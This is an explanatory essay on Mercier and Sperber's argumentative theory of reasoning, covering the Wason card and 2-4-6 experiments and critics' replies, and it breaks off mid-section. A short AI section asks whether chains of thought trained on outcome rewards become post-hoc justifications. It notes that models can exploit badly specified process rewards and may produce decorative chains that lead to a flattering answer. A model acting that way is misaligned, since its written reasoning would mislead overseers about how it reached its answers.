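# The argumentative theory of reasoning, and whether trained chains of thought become justifications

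## What reasoning, justification and a chain of thought are

The argumentative theory of reasoning is a hypothesis, proposed by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to convince others with arguments and to judge the arguments others give them. *Why do humans reason* (2011) contrasts this with what Mercier and Sperber call the classical view, which goes back to Descartes and the ancient Greeks. On the classical view, reasoning exists to improve the reasoner's own beliefs and decisions.

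The theory tries to explain why people do badly at simple logic on their own but argue rather well with others. When people are told that if there is a vowel on a card then there is an even number on it, and that this card has no even number, on average about 40% fail to conclude that it has no vowel. But when the psychologist Lauren Resnick and her colleagues put people who disagreed about an issue into groups of three and analysed the debates, they found that the participants built complex arguments and criticised each other's. If reasoning is a tool for getting one's own beliefs right, it ought to work best when people are alone and uninterrupted.

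Many language models, the programs behind chatbots, now write out what looks like reasoning before they answer, and developers train them by rewarding right answers. This raises the related question of whether the models use the written reasoning to find the answer or only to justify it.

### Inference, intuition and argument

Mercier and Sperber use "inference" broadly, for any process that produces new mental representations from existing ones. Most inference is unlike deliberate thought. For example, judging how far away a cup is, or how hard to pull to lift it, takes inference, none of which reaches awareness. An intuition is an inference whose result reaches awareness, usually with a feeling of confidence, while the process stays hidden. *Précis of The Enigma of Reason* (Mercier and Sperber, 2019) gives the example of glancing at a dish on another table in a restaurant and feeling sure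 that you will love it, without knowing why.

In another of Mercier and Sperber's examples, a man believes that his keys are in his trousers because he remembers putting them there. He does not consider reasons to think they are in his jacket, or even infer that they are not there, although this follows from what he believes. When someone asks why he thinks the keys are in his trousers, he answers that he put them there last night and has not touched them since. He has now produced an argument, which is a conclusion together with reasons for accepting it. His belief about the keys has not changed, but he is now aware of his reason as a reason. This is what Mercier and Sperber mean by reasoning proper, an inference in which a person is aware of the premises as well as the conclusion and takes the premises to support it.

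An inference is a process, with causes and effects, and an argument is something one could write down. The philosopher Gilbert Harman warned that people constantly confuse the two, and Mercier and Sperber repeat his warning. The steps of an argument need not match the steps by which anyone reached its conclusion. For example, most people find "I think, therefore I am" convincing, though hardly anyone came to believe in their own existence that way.

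Mercier and Sperber also make a more contentious claim about how reasoning works, which is that it is itself a kind of intuition about reasons. On their account, it simply strikes the man with the keys that having put them in his trousers is a good reason to look there, and he doesn't have to work this out. Many psychologists instead hold a dual-process theory, in which a fast, automatic System 1 supplies answers and a slow, deliberate System 2 (reasoning) corrects them. A reader could reject Mercier and Sperber's claim about how reasoning works and still accept that it evolved for argument.

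The idea that reasoning is tied to conversation is an old one. Until the modern era, Western thinkers largely treated reasoning and argumentation as the same thing, and the sharp separation came after Descartes. Today, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reasoning is commonly defined as a private act of weighing reasons, and argumentation as an exchange of reasons between at least two people.

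### The Wason selection task

Much of the evidence about solitary reasoning comes from one puzzle, which the English psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the sides facing up show E, K, 4 and 7. The experimenter states the rule that if one side of a card shows a vowel, the number on its other side must be even. Participants have to say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

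People usually answer E and 4, but the correct answer is E and 7. Only a card with a vowel on one side and an odd number on the other can break the rule, so the cards to turn over are the ones showing a vowel or an odd number.

| Card | What the other side could show | Could it break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| E | An even or an odd number | Yes, if the number is odd |
| K | An even or an odd number | No, the rule makes no claim about consonants |
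| 4 | A vowel or a consonant | No, a vowel fits the rule and a consonant is irrelevant |
| 7 | A vowel or a consonant | Yes, if the letter is a vowel |

The rule requires vowels to have even numbers behind them, but consonants may have them too. The 4 is still tempting because the rule mentions even numbers. The 7 is easy to overlook because people must first infer from the rule that a card without an even number must not have a vowel. Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021) give an easier example of the same inference in *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*. If I am standing on Tower Bridge, I must be in London, so if I am not in London, I cannot be on Tower Bridge.

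People find the problem very hard with letters and numbers. Of the 128 students Wason first gave it to, five solved it. He also had trouble talking people out of their mistakes. Some turned over the 7 at his request, found a vowel, and still maintained that they hadn't needed to choose that card. The science magazine Nautilus quotes a participant who told him, "I feel very unhappy about my original choice", but added that they would choose the same cards again.

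Some researchers dispute that E and 7 is the only sensible answer. That answer depends on reading "if" as logicians do, so that a single vowel with an odd number makes the rule false and nothing else counts against it. *From is to ought, and back* discusses the work of the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, who instead read the rule as a claim about the probability of an even number given a vowel. On that reading, turning over the 4 can be a reasonable way to gather evidence. The dispute matters for whether to call the usual answer irrational, but less for whether people can recognise the logicians' answer once another person argues for it.

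### Three things called justification

When you ask people to justify a belief, they may give the reason that led them to it, a reason they found afterwards, or whatever they think will persuade you.

A case by the philosopher Keith Lehrer, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, shows that these can differ. A lawyer's client is accused of eight murders. The evidence points to his guilt in the first seven, and everyone assumes that he committed the eighth. The lawyer, who is superstitious, consults fortune-telling cards and believes them when they indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then re-examines the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that shows the client is innocent of it. He can see that the reasoning is correct. But he badly wants the culprit in all eight murders to have been found, and the reasoning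 alone could never have overcome that wish, so he remains convinced only because of his faith in the cards.

Suppose the lawyer in Lehrer's story presents his complicated reasoning to a jury to persuade them. The cards led to his belief, and he found the reasoning afterwards, but it is still a good argument and the jury would be right to accept it. Philosophers disagree about whether the lawyer himself knows that his client is innocent. Lehrer thought the reasoning could give him knowledge, while Alvin Goldman replied that a man who bases his belief on the cards alone does not have it.

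A reason found after reaching a conclusion can still be a good one, but the word "rationalization" usually implies something worse. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) uses it for cases where something with little bearing on the truth, such as self-interest, makes a person favour a conclusion and then biases both their search for justifications and their assessment of them.

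Actions raise the same problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reasons for Action*, a government taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it. The government may be acting for that reason, or because some ministers hold shares in a low-sugar drinks company. In either case, it would presumably cite child obesity in its press release.

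The philosopher Kevin McCain suggests, roughly, that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second in a regular way. The lawyer would stop believing in his client's innocence without the fortune-telling cards, but would go on believing in it without the complicated reasoning, so by this test the cards cause his belief and the reasoning doesn't. This is difficult to test in real people because no one can directly remove a reason from someone's mind, so psychologists have had to find indirect methods.

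Mercier and Sperber's account centres on reasons meant for other people. Their later work gives reason two social functions: convincing others, and justifying oneself to people judging one's competence and fairness. They now call this wider account "interactionist", and it still includes the original claim about argument. They consider the use of reasons in private thought a by-product.

### What a chain of thought is and how outcome rewards train it

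A language model takes in text and predicts the next small piece, which then becomes part of the input for predicting the one after it. Its chain of thought is the text it writes between a question and its answer. Given Wason's four cards, a model might write that the rule fails only if a card has a vowel on one side and an odd number on the other, and that only E and 7 could turn out to be such a card, before answering "E and 7".

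A chain of thought is written as an argument, but it may not report the inference that produced the answer. It can do so because the model takes its own earlier text as input and can use an early step to work out a later one, as a person uses a carried digit in long addition. But the model also does much computation that never appears as words, and if that computation settled the answer before the explanation began, the chain is post-hoc reasoning. "Faithfulness" is the usual term for how far a chain reports what produced the answer. Plausibility is poor evidence of faithfulness. *TRACE* (2026) points out that a model can write a plausible chain simply because those words and steps often occur together in its training text.

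*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) separates two properties that readers tend to assume a chain of thought has. A chain is causally important if it reflects how the model reached its answer. It is verifiable if its steps are explicit and reliable enough to lead an outside checker to the same answer. The lawyer's complicated reasoning would be verifiable without being causally important. Researchers can test a model's chain for causal importance by cutting it short and seeing whether the answer changes, which they cannot do with the lawyer.

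Developers improve these chains largely through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. To make a model better at puzzles like Wason's, for example, a developer has it write many attempts at a question, each with a chain of thought and a final answer. A program checks only the final answer, giving one point for "E and 7" and none for "E and 4". A score like this, based on the final answer alone, is called an outcome reward. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely, and repeats this over many questions. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, gives the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as its example. It says the method is appealing because no one has to mark the intermediate steps, and because whether a final answer is correct is usually a clear matter of fact.

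The drawback is that the score covers the whole attempt. A chain that reaches E and 7 by sound reasoning earns the point, and so does one that picks the 7 because it is a lucky number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that outcome rewards "do not explain which reasoning step caused success or failure". Developers can also score the steps, using process rewards, but these are harder to collect, and a model can learn to exploit them if the scoring is badly specified.

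When a model cannot answer a question without working it out, outcome rewards will favour chains that contain the working, even if nobody reads them, because those chains end in the right answer more often. There is more reason to worry that the chain is decoration when the model would have got the answer anyway, because the reward then does little to favour one chain over another. The worry is greater still when the rewarded answer is not the true one (for instance, because the people scoring the answers like to hear that they are right), since training then favours whatever chain leads to that answer.

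### The two questions

Mercier and Sperber derive predictions from their claim that human reasoning is built for argument. People producing arguments should look mostly for reasons that support their own side, which psychologists call myside bias. They should be more objective when they evaluate arguments than when they produce them, and they should reason best in discussion with people who disagree with them. Mercier and Sperber accept that their hypothesis would be false if the main features of reasoning fit some other function better.

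*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) applies the theory to language models. It argues that an exchange with a model looks like the dialogue in which reasoning works, but is structured like the solitary reasoning in which it fails, because there is only one side, and that side has plenty of fluent reasons. The parallel with human reasoning is suggestive but incomplete. A human speaker succeeds when a listener accepts the argument, so the listener's judgement puts some pressure on the reasons. In training on outcomes, a program checks only whether the answer is "E and 7". The reasons don't affect the result, so the check doesn't push the model to be either persuasive or candid. Only experiments on models can settle what their chains of thought become under that kind of training.

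## The evolutionary case that reasoning is for argument

Reasoning is slow, tiring and often wrong, so its evolution needs explaining. The classical view is that people evolved to reason because better beliefs and decisions help them survive. Mercier and Sperber ask why, if reasoning is such a useful general-purpose tool, only humans evolved it, and why they are so bad at it. As Mercier recounts, Sperber began to question the classical view in 2000 and 2001, and the two set out their full alternative in 2011.

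### What "function" means

In biology, a function of a trait is an effect that explains why the trait evolved and persisted. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. A trait can have several functions, and its main function is the one it is best adapted for. Mercier and Sperber give the example of human feet, which people use for both walking and running. People put the whole sole on the ground, which suits walking better than running, and this is strong evidence that walking is their main function.

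Mercier and Sperber claim that reasoning is better adapted to arguing than to thinking alone. They accept that thinking alone sometimes helps people correct a mistake, and that this may even have helped reasoning evolve. So an example of someone solving a problem alone doesn't refute the theory. The theory should be judged by whether the peculiar features of reasoning make more sense as adaptations for arguing or for thinking alone.

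### From dishonest speakers to arguments

The evolutionary argument starts from a problem that affects all animal communication. Communication has to benefit both sides, because otherwise senders would stop signalling or receivers would stop paying attention. But a sender can often gain by misleading the receiver. For example, someone who wants the last of the meat might tell everyone else that it has gone bad.

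Some signals solve this problem because they are hard to fake. A peacock's tail is a reliable sign of strength because a weak bird could not spare the resources to grow one. Saying "I am not mute" also proves itself, but hardly any other statement does. For example, "the meat has gone bad" is just as easy to say when it is false.

Listeners therefore need ways to protect themselves, which Mercier and Sperber call epistemic vigilance. They check the speaker, giving more or less trust depending on how competent and well-meaning the speaker seems. Three-year-olds already take competence into account in a basic way, and children learn to distrust malevolent informants between the ages of three and six. Listeners also check the message. To understand a claim, they have to bring to mind things they already believe, and this can reveal a conflict.

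Vigilance blocks true messages as well as false ones. A listener who rejects everything that conflicts with their beliefs, unless it comes from someone they trust a great deal, will miss many chances to find out that they are wrong. Speakers also lose out when they have something true and useful to say and nobody believes them.

Arguments are a way around this. The speaker finds premises that the listener already believes, or will accept on trust, and shows that accepting them but rejecting the conclusion would be less coherent than accepting both. *The Argumentative Theory* (Mercier, 2016) illustrates this with a couple, Sarah and Martin. Sarah plans to take subway line A. If Martin just tells her to take line B, she may ignore him, but if he says that line A wasn't working that morning, she will probably change her plans. She still has to trust him, but only about a simple fact, and she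 can judge for herself what it means for her journey.

Once listeners check messages for coherence, speakers benefit from showing that their messages are coherent. Some speakers will then offer bad arguments, hoping nobody notices, so listeners benefit from getting better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Mercier and Sperber describe the result as a kind of arms race, at least in some cultures. On their account, reasoning is the ability that speakers use to produce arguments and listeners use to evaluate them.

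Each step is plausible, but early arguments left almost no archaeological evidence. Mercier and Sperber can point only to anthropologists' reports that people in small-scale societies argue with one another. They acknowledge that readers may dismiss the hypothesis as a "just so story", and they base their case on its predictions about how people reason now.

### What the theory predicts

Mercier and Sperber look for what they call signature effects, which are strengths and weaknesses that reasoning should have if its main function is argument. They predict that:

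- People are good at producing and evaluating arguments when they are really arguing with someone.
- Reasoning gives its best results in groups, especially when the members disagree.
- People show myside bias when they produce arguments, because nobody wins an argument by supporting the other side. They show much less of it when they evaluate arguments, because a listener who can never be persuaded gains nothing from listening.
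- People who reason alone about one of their opinions mostly prepare to defend it, as if someone were about to challenge them.
- People who reason about a decision are drawn towards the option that is easiest to justify, even when another option is better.

Mercier later added that people should be lazy when they produce arguments. Suppose Martin wants to rent an apartment in Brooklyn because his commute would be shorter. Sarah objects that hers would be longer, and he answers that she goes to work only twice a week. He could have prepared for this objection, but she might just as easily have said that she has had the longer commute for years, or that she would have to travel at rush hour. Waiting to see which objection she raises takes less work. But people should be demanding when they evaluate others' arguments, because a careless listener is easily misled.

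The theory also predicts that discussion will go badly when everyone in a group already agrees. They will all produce reasons for the shared opinion and have little motive to check them, so the group may become more extreme.

### What would count against it

The theory fails if another function fits reasoning better, or if researchers don't find the signature effects. The psychologist Ira Noveck asked for more definite conditions, and *Replies to Critics* (Mercier and Sperber, 2019) gives several. Evidence that people are deeply biased against good arguments for views they reject would count against the theory, because such listeners could not benefit from argument. The theory would also be weaker if myside bias were common in perception, memory and the rest of the mind, since the bias would then be a by-product of how minds work in general and not a special feature of reasoning.

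They make equally specific predictions about choices that people make because those choices are easy to justify. If reasoning leads people to a particular poor choice, they should make it more often when they have to answer for it and less often when a second task is occupying their attention. Other animals should not make the same mistake. The justifications people give should fit their choices and seem fairly convincing to others.

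The prediction about groups is harder to test. Mercier and Sperber discuss twelve Quakers who campaigned against the British slave trade. Because the twelve agreed with each other, they might have talked each other into demanding the immediate emancipation of every slave, which was unrealistic at the time. Instead they settled on ending the trade. Mercier and Sperber suggest that the twelve agreed about the goal but disagreed about how to reach it, so they could still argue usefully. This may well be true, but almost any group that agrees about one thing disagrees about another. Researchers can test the prediction only if they establish what the members disagree about before they see how the discussion turns out.

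### What the 2017 book added

*The Enigma of Reason* (Mercier and Sperber, 2017) kept the claim that reasoning is for argument and made it part of a larger account. It also kept the idea that people recognise good reasons by intuition. Every argument has to end in steps that simply seem to follow, because if people needed a further argument to see that each step followed, they would need another for that one, and so on without end. The book describes reason as a specialised mental mechanism whose only function is to produce these intuitions.

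The larger change was adding justification as a second function. Someone who misses a meeting and explains that their child was ill is trying to show that they acted reasonably and that others can still rely on them, rather than to persuade anyone of a disputed claim about the child. Listeners can use the same reason to judge whether both are true.

Mercier and Sperber see no sharp line between justifying and arguing, because people can use the same reason for both. But they distinguish justifications from explanations in general. A participant in an experiment who says "I'm too tired to think" has explained their answer without giving a reason to believe it is correct.

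On this account, the reasons people give are rather poor evidence of how they reached their conclusions. When Noveck asked what to make of the justifications that participants give in experiments, Mercier and Sperber replied that these reasons probably played no part in producing the answers, and that this is true of most of the reasons people give.

### Who gains from an argument

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the 2011 paper with commentaries by other researchers and a reply. Several commentators doubted that natural selection would favour an ability to argue.

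In *Reasoning as a lie detection device*, Jean-Louis Dessalles agreed that reasoning is for argument but asked how arguing benefits the speaker. Arguments may improve a group's shared knowledge, but natural selection doesn't favour a trait just because it is good for the group. He proposed that people argue to show off their ability to spot lies and errors, which earns them status. As evidence, he said the journal's commentators would presumably have been less keen to contribute if it had left out their names.

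Mercier and Sperber replied that they had never meant to rely on the good of the group. In their view, speakers argue for whatever it benefits them to have others believe, and listeners evaluate arguments because they benefit from being well informed. They also doubted that arguments are mainly for display, and wrote that an argument is more like a crow's tail than a peacock's. They pointed out that people usually offer the first passable argument that comes to mind and look for a better one only if it fails. This is a good reply, because anyone who wanted to impress an audience would presumably take more trouble.

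Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, raises a related objection about myside bias, which he takes to be the main experimental evidence for the theory. He says Mercier and Sperber have not adequately argued that bringing other people round to your beliefs is an evolutionary advantage. Often it isn't. If you believe that the best fruit grows across the river, you may do better by keeping quiet. The reply to Dessalles deals with this case, since you would argue only when it benefited you, but it raises another problem. If people argue for whatever it is useful for others to believe, they should be biased towards useful conclusions, whereas myside bias is supposed to favour the opinions they already hold.

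The interests of speaker and listener coincide when they have to act together. Sarah and Martin will live in the same apartment, so each wants the other to share their opinion of it. A hunter who thinks the deer went north wants the rest of the party to agree. Mercier and Sperber mention coordination as a common case in which speaker and listener both gain from sharing true information, and their argument is most convincing there. But it works only if such cases were common enough among early humans to shape how people reason in general, and nobody has measured how common they were.

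Robert Sternberg, in *When reasoning is persuasive but wrong*, imagined two people who disagree about whether they are in danger, perhaps from a bear. Both argue well, but only the one who is right survives. He concluded that evolution must reward true beliefs and not persuasive arguments. Mercier and Sperber don't deny that true beliefs about bears are useful, but they think people get most such beliefs from perception and intuition, without considering reasons. They also complained that several commentators had overlooked the half of their theory about listeners. On their account, speakers want to persuade but listeners want the truth, and arguing would be pointless if listeners couldn't tell good arguments from bad.

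John Opfer and Vladimir Sloutsky, in *On the design and function of rational arguments*, doubted that listeners can tell sound arguments from unsound ones. They argued that an emotional appeal is easier to produce than a valid argument and may persuade more people, so they saw no reason for evolution to favour valid arguments. Mercier and Sperber answered that emotional appeals benefit speakers only as long as listeners give in to them. They cited experiments in which people were better at accepting only the sound arguments when they were motivated to think carefully.

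Opfer and Sloutsky also questioned the comparison with feet. To show that feet are designed for walking, you have to show that a differently shaped foot would walk worse, not just that walking strengthens the foot. In the same way, if people reason better during arguments, that shows that arguing is good for reasoning, but not that reasoning is built for arguing. This objection seems right, and it makes good performance in groups weaker evidence, since a thinker of almost any kind might benefit from having someone point out their mistakes. But myside bias is more like the shape of the foot, because it is a feature of reasoning itself, and it would be strange to build it into a tool for finding the truth on one's own.

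In another commentary, the philosopher Maralee Harrell questioned whether people have the skills the theory requires. She argued that people without training are generally poor at understanding, evaluating and producing arguments. For example, untrained college students can find the conclusion of a simple argument, but without prompting they are poor at identifying the premises or how they support it. Mercier and Sperber replied that someone might argue well without being able to diagram an argument, just as plenty of people speak fluently without being able to say what a verb is.

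### Other things reasoning might be for

Even if reasoning first evolved for argument, it may have taken on another function since. Biologists call this exaptation. Feathers, for instance, probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, suggests that reasoning changed in a similar way and now supports reflective thinking and decisions based on their likely consequences.

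Evans does not defend the simplest form of the classical view. In the 1970s he and Wason proposed that people pick cards in the selection task by intuition and then use reasoning to justify their choice. But he adds that people sometimes hold back the intuitive answer when they cannot justify it, so reasoning does some good even in this task. He also thinks that Mercier and Sperber too readily assume that learning can handle new situations. The kind of learning that humans share with other animals repeats what worked before, which is little use when nothing similar has happened. Political leaders have refrained from using nuclear weapons since 1945, presumably because they could imagine the consequences.

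Mercier and Sperber replied that imagination and simulation may do most of this, and that it isn't clear what reasoning adds. They did not rule out that solitary reasoning is now useful enough to count as one of reasoning's functions, but insisted only that reasoning's apparent failings make more sense if argument is its main function. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the title of Evans's commentary suggests. Both sides can accept that reasoning began with argument and that people now also use it alone. They differ over how much evolution has since adapted it to solitary use.

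The philosopher Keith Frankish, in *Reasoning, argumentation, and cognition*, suggested a private use for the biases. People often do better to stick with a decision than to keep changing their minds, and they like to have settled opinions. They may therefore collect arguments for what they have decided so that they don't waver later. Mercier and Sperber answered that if weak resolve had been a serious problem, natural selection would have strengthened people's resolve directly. This reply is not very convincing, because evolution often adapts existing traits, and people who could already produce one-sided arguments for others might easily have come to use them on themselves.

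Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran, in *Reasoning as deliberative in function but dialogic in structure and origin*, take a third position, drawn from the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky. In this view, reasoning is conversation that people have learned to carry on in their heads, and its main purpose is to help them reach new conclusions. They point out that people in groups often change their minds and find the right answer, whereas if reasoning were for persuasion, you might expect discussion to make them better at defending what they already thought.

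Mercier and Sperber can explain this, because they think that reasoning is also for evaluating what others say. They then tried to use the Vygotskian idea to support their own theory. They say that a programmer who wanted a computer to reason by itself would not need to make it argue with an imaginary partner, so if people's private reasoning has that form, this is a sign of what it was originally for. But Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran would also expect private reasoning to show signs of its origin, since they too think it comes from conversation. They concede that myside bias fits the argumentative theory better than their own, because someone who wants to reach the truth has no good reason to look mainly for evidence that they are right.

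Finally, people may use reasons to show which side they are on. David Pietraszewski argued in *What is argument for?* that agreeing and disagreeing are ways to signal alliances, so who is arguing can matter as much as what they say. Karolina Prochownik made a similar suggestion about the 2017 book. Mercier and Sperber accept that people use reasons this way, but point out that people can also show loyalty with a plain statement of opinion or a political badge. Signalling loyalty therefore doesn't explain why people give reasons in particular.

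### Modules, culture and the definition of reasoning

Kim Sterelny's review of the book, *Why reason?* (2018), found the case that reasoning evolved for public purposes persuasive, apart from a few minor complaints. But he was sceptical that reason is a module, a mental mechanism specialised for a particular task, such as recognising faces. Chater and Oaksford's review, *The enigma is not entirely dispelled*, thought the book made a good case for treating reasoning as a type of intuition. It also asked in what sense reason could be a module, and how one person's rationality relates to the rationality that emerges when several people interact.

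The 2011 paper described reasoning as specialised, even though people can reason about anything, because the mechanism judges only whether a reason supports a conclusion. In *Why a modular approach to reason?*, Mercier and Sperber replied to Sterelny, to Chater and Oaksford, and to the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes. Mercier and Sperber argued that the usual objections apply to modules as the philosopher Jerry Fodor described them, and not to the looser notion that they and many biologists use. Sterelny's position shows that little in the evolutionary argument depends on whether reasoning is a module, since listeners would gain from being able to evaluate arguments even if they did so with general intelligence.

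A more serious challenge is that people might learn how to reason from their culture. Dutilh Novaes sketched an alternative in which social surroundings shape how people produce and evaluate arguments, and she doubted that myside bias is an adaptation. Cathal O'Madagain likewise argued that Mercier and Sperber underestimate cultural transmission, since children learn which arguments are weak partly from parents and teachers.

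Mercier and Sperber agreed that culture matters, especially for producing arguments, where children need a lot of feedback. A child eventually learns that "because I want it" is not a good reason to grab a toy. But they noted that adults in many societies rarely give children reasons for anything, and that children in such societies still learn to tell some strong arguments from weak ones, citing a study of young Maya children. They also admitted that a young child who hears a reason in an experiment like this may treat it as another piece of information, without understanding that it is meant to support a conclusion. Until someone rules this out, the experiments with young children give only modest support to the claim that the ability to evaluate arguments is innate.

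How much the theory explains also depends on what counts as reasoning. Darcia Narvaez, another of the 2011 commentators, objected that it leaves out practical thinking, such as our ancestors working out why a hunt had failed or when to move to a new foraging ground. Mercier and Sperber replied that intuition guides the vast majority of actions, and that such actions fall outside their definition of reasoning. Mascarenhas (2019) accepts that they have identified a distinctive part of human thought, but says that psychologists of reasoning have long studied much more than the use of reasons, so the theory doesn't discredit their work as a whole. Mercier and Sperber answered that they were disputing the narrower claim that deliberate reasoning exists to correct intuitions.

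Their definition is reasonable, but it makes the theory more modest than its slogan. A hunter who silently pictures where the deer will go is not reasoning in their sense, but he is if he asks himself whether the broken branches are a good reason to think the deer went north. Mercier and Sperber have to show that this second kind of thinking is better adapted to argument, and their theory doesn't cover most of what people ordinarily call thinking.

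### Predictions that other theories share

In the 2011 paper, Mercier and Sperber concede that "most of these predictions can be derived from other theories". Psychologists already had theories of why people reason towards conclusions they want and choose options they can easily justify, and Mercier and Sperber say they borrowed extensively from those theories. They also drew mainly on experiments that others had already published, so many of their predictions were explanations of known results.

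Mercier and Sperber reply that the older theories describe these habits without explaining why people have them, whereas the argumentative theory explains them all at once. This is an advantage, but a limited one, because a result that two theories both predict is no reason to prefer either. An evolutionary explanation can also tie together many known facts and still be a just-so story.

The theory gets more support from cases where its rivals make different predictions. Mercier and Sperber identify one kind. Good decisions are usually easier to justify than bad ones, so a mechanism for finding good decisions would mostly make the same choices as a mechanism for finding justifiable ones. The two would differ only when the worse choice is easier to defend. Mercier and Sperber admit that such cases may be rare, and that psychology journals probably make them seem more common than they are,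 because it is easier to publish a finding that reasoning leads people astray than a finding that it worked.

The predicted difference between producing and evaluating arguments also helps test the theory. If people were simply careless, or attached to their own opinions, they should judge other people's arguments as badly as they construct their own. Frankish's proposal is harder to separate from the theory, because someone trying to maintain their own resolve would also collect one-sided arguments. But they should do so whether or not they expect an audience, while that expectation should affect someone preparing to persuade others or justify themselves to them.

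## Logic experiments on people reasoning alone

If reasoning is for argument, people who reason alone should mostly look for reasons to keep the answer they already have. Psychologists gave people logic puzzles to solve alone and collected evidence on this for decades before anyone proposed the argumentative theory.

### Choosing cards, then defending them

Only about 10% of people working alone solve Wason's four-card problem, according to Mercier and Sperber. Wason first thought that people choose E and 4 because they are trying to prove the rule true.

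In 1973 Evans and Lynch tested this explanation by adding a "not" to the rule, as Lucas (2007) describes in a thesis on the selection task. Suppose the rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, then it does not have an even number on the other. Only a vowel with an even number would break this rule, so the right cards are now E and 4. Someone trying to prove the rule true would switch to E and 7, but people keep choosing E and 4. They seem to pick whichever cards the rule mentions, a habit that psychologists call matching bias.

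So people's card choices are weak evidence of whether they want to confirm the rule. In 1975 Wason and Evans gave people both kinds of rule and asked them to justify their choices. People chose the same cards each time, but with the ordinary rule they talked about proving it true, and with the negative rule they talked about proving it false. If they had chosen cards for the negative rule by looking for a way to break it, they could have done the same with the ordinary one. Wason and Evans concluded that people had picked the cards because of matching bias and that their explanations were rationalizations.

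Evans and Wason followed this up in 1976 by giving separate groups different solutions to a reasoning problem and telling each group that its solution was correct. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they were given, and were generally very confident in those reasons. Their confidence is partly excusable, since an experimenter's word is normally a good reason to think an answer is right. Defending an answer you were given is also different from defending your own. But the experiment shows that people can confidently justify an answer without having worked it out.

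Thinking may still change a few choices. Lucas describes experiments in which Roberts and Newton gave people two seconds to respond to each card. These people chose slightly more of the cards named in the rule than people who could take their time, so some of those with more time had probably rejected their first impulse. But Roberts and Newton found no significant evidence that the extra time led to many more correct answers.

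Mercier and Sperber conclude that the bias in this task is in how people defend their first choice, not in the choice itself.

### Guessing the rule behind 2, 4, 6

In another of Wason's puzzles, from 1960, the experimenter thinks of a rule about sequences of three numbers and tells participants that 2, 4, 6 fits it. They propose sequences of their own, hear whether each one fits, and announce the rule when they think they know it. Many people guess that the numbers must be even and go up in twos. They try 10, 12, 14 and then 16, 18, 20, and the experimenter says yes each time. But the rule is just that the numbers go up. *When Falsification is the Only Path to Truth* (Cowley and Byrne, 2005) reports that only 21% of Wason's participants got it right on their first announcement.

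Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that this apparent refusal to consider being wrong is mostly a more sensible habit, which they call a positive test strategy. People test a hypothesis by trying cases that they expect to fit it. For example, an astronomer who thinks she knows what kinds of stars have planets might point her telescope at one of those stars. If it has no planets, she learns that she was wrong.

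Whether a positive test can expose a mistake depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. Suppose someone's hypothesis is that the numbers go up in twos:

| True rule | Sequence that fits the hypothesis and could refute it | Sequence that breaks the hypothesis and could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Any ascending numbers | None | 2, 4, 7 (the answer is yes) |
| Three even numbers | 1, 3, 5 (the answer is no) | 4, 6, 2 (the answer is yes) |
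| Consecutive even numbers, ascending | 1, 3, 5 (the answer is no) | None |

In Wason's puzzle, the rule is that the numbers go up. Someone who guesses that they go up in twos, and tries only sequences that do, will always be told yes. Wason designed the puzzle this way to show the dangers of seeking confirmation. But if the rule were narrower than the guess, someone who tried only sequences that broke their guess would be equally stuck, because the answer would always be no. Klayman and Ha argue that under realistic conditions, positive testing (trying examples that fit a hypothesis) is often a very good way to find out whether the hypothesis is true.

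A small change to the puzzle supports them. In 1980, Tweney and colleagues told participants that every sequence was either a "DAX" or a "MED". The hidden rule was that ascending sequences were DAX and all others were MED. People treated these as two rules to discover and looked for examples of each. They tried sequences that broke their hypothesis even less often than usual, but they solved the puzzle much more often.

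Mercier and Sperber accept all this. In their view, people who try 10, 12, 14 are trusting an intuition rather than reasoning, like a man who looks for his keys in the trousers where he remembers leaving them. They are struck by how hard it is to get people to correct this approach by reasoning. Even when experimenters tell people to try to falsify their own hypothesis, fewer than one in ten manage it.

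That figure depends on what counts as trying to falsify a hypothesis. Cowley and Byrne describe a 1996 experiment in which Poletiek told participants to test their hypothesis in a way that would get it rejected. More than half of the sequences they proposed did break their hypothesis. Someone who believed the rule was "up in twos" might try 5, 10, 15. But participants expected the experimenter to say that these sequences didn't fit the rule, which would have supported their hypothesis, so Poletiek counted them as attempts to confirm. This seems rather harsh. To count as falsifying, participants had to expect a guess they had just made to be wrong, which would be odd. And someone who tries 5, 10, 15 and hears that it fits the rule has refuted "up in twos", whatever they expected.

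People are better at testing a hypothesis when it belongs to somebody else, and Mercier and Sperber take this as a sign that people can falsify when they have a reason to argue. Cowley and Byrne invented a participant called Peter and asked people to test his hypothesis. In one experiment, some people learned that Peter believed the rule was "even numbers ascending in twos" and also learned the true rule, and 90% of their tests were attempts to falsify his hypothesis. Among people who heard the same hypothesis without learning the true rule, 22% of tests were. Attributing the hypothesis to Peter was therefore not enough to make most people try to refute it unless they also knew he was wrong.

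In a second experiment, people were better at falsifying a poor hypothesis when it was Peter's than when it was their own. This is better evidence for Mercier and Sperber's theory because it directly compares how people test their own hypotheses and someone else's. Together, the experiments suggest that people look for counterexamples when they doubt a hypothesis, and that they are slower to doubt their own.

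### Rules that people want to be false

If people look for counterexamples when they want to reject something, the four-card problem should become easier when they dislike the rule. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan tested this with students at Cornell University in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002).

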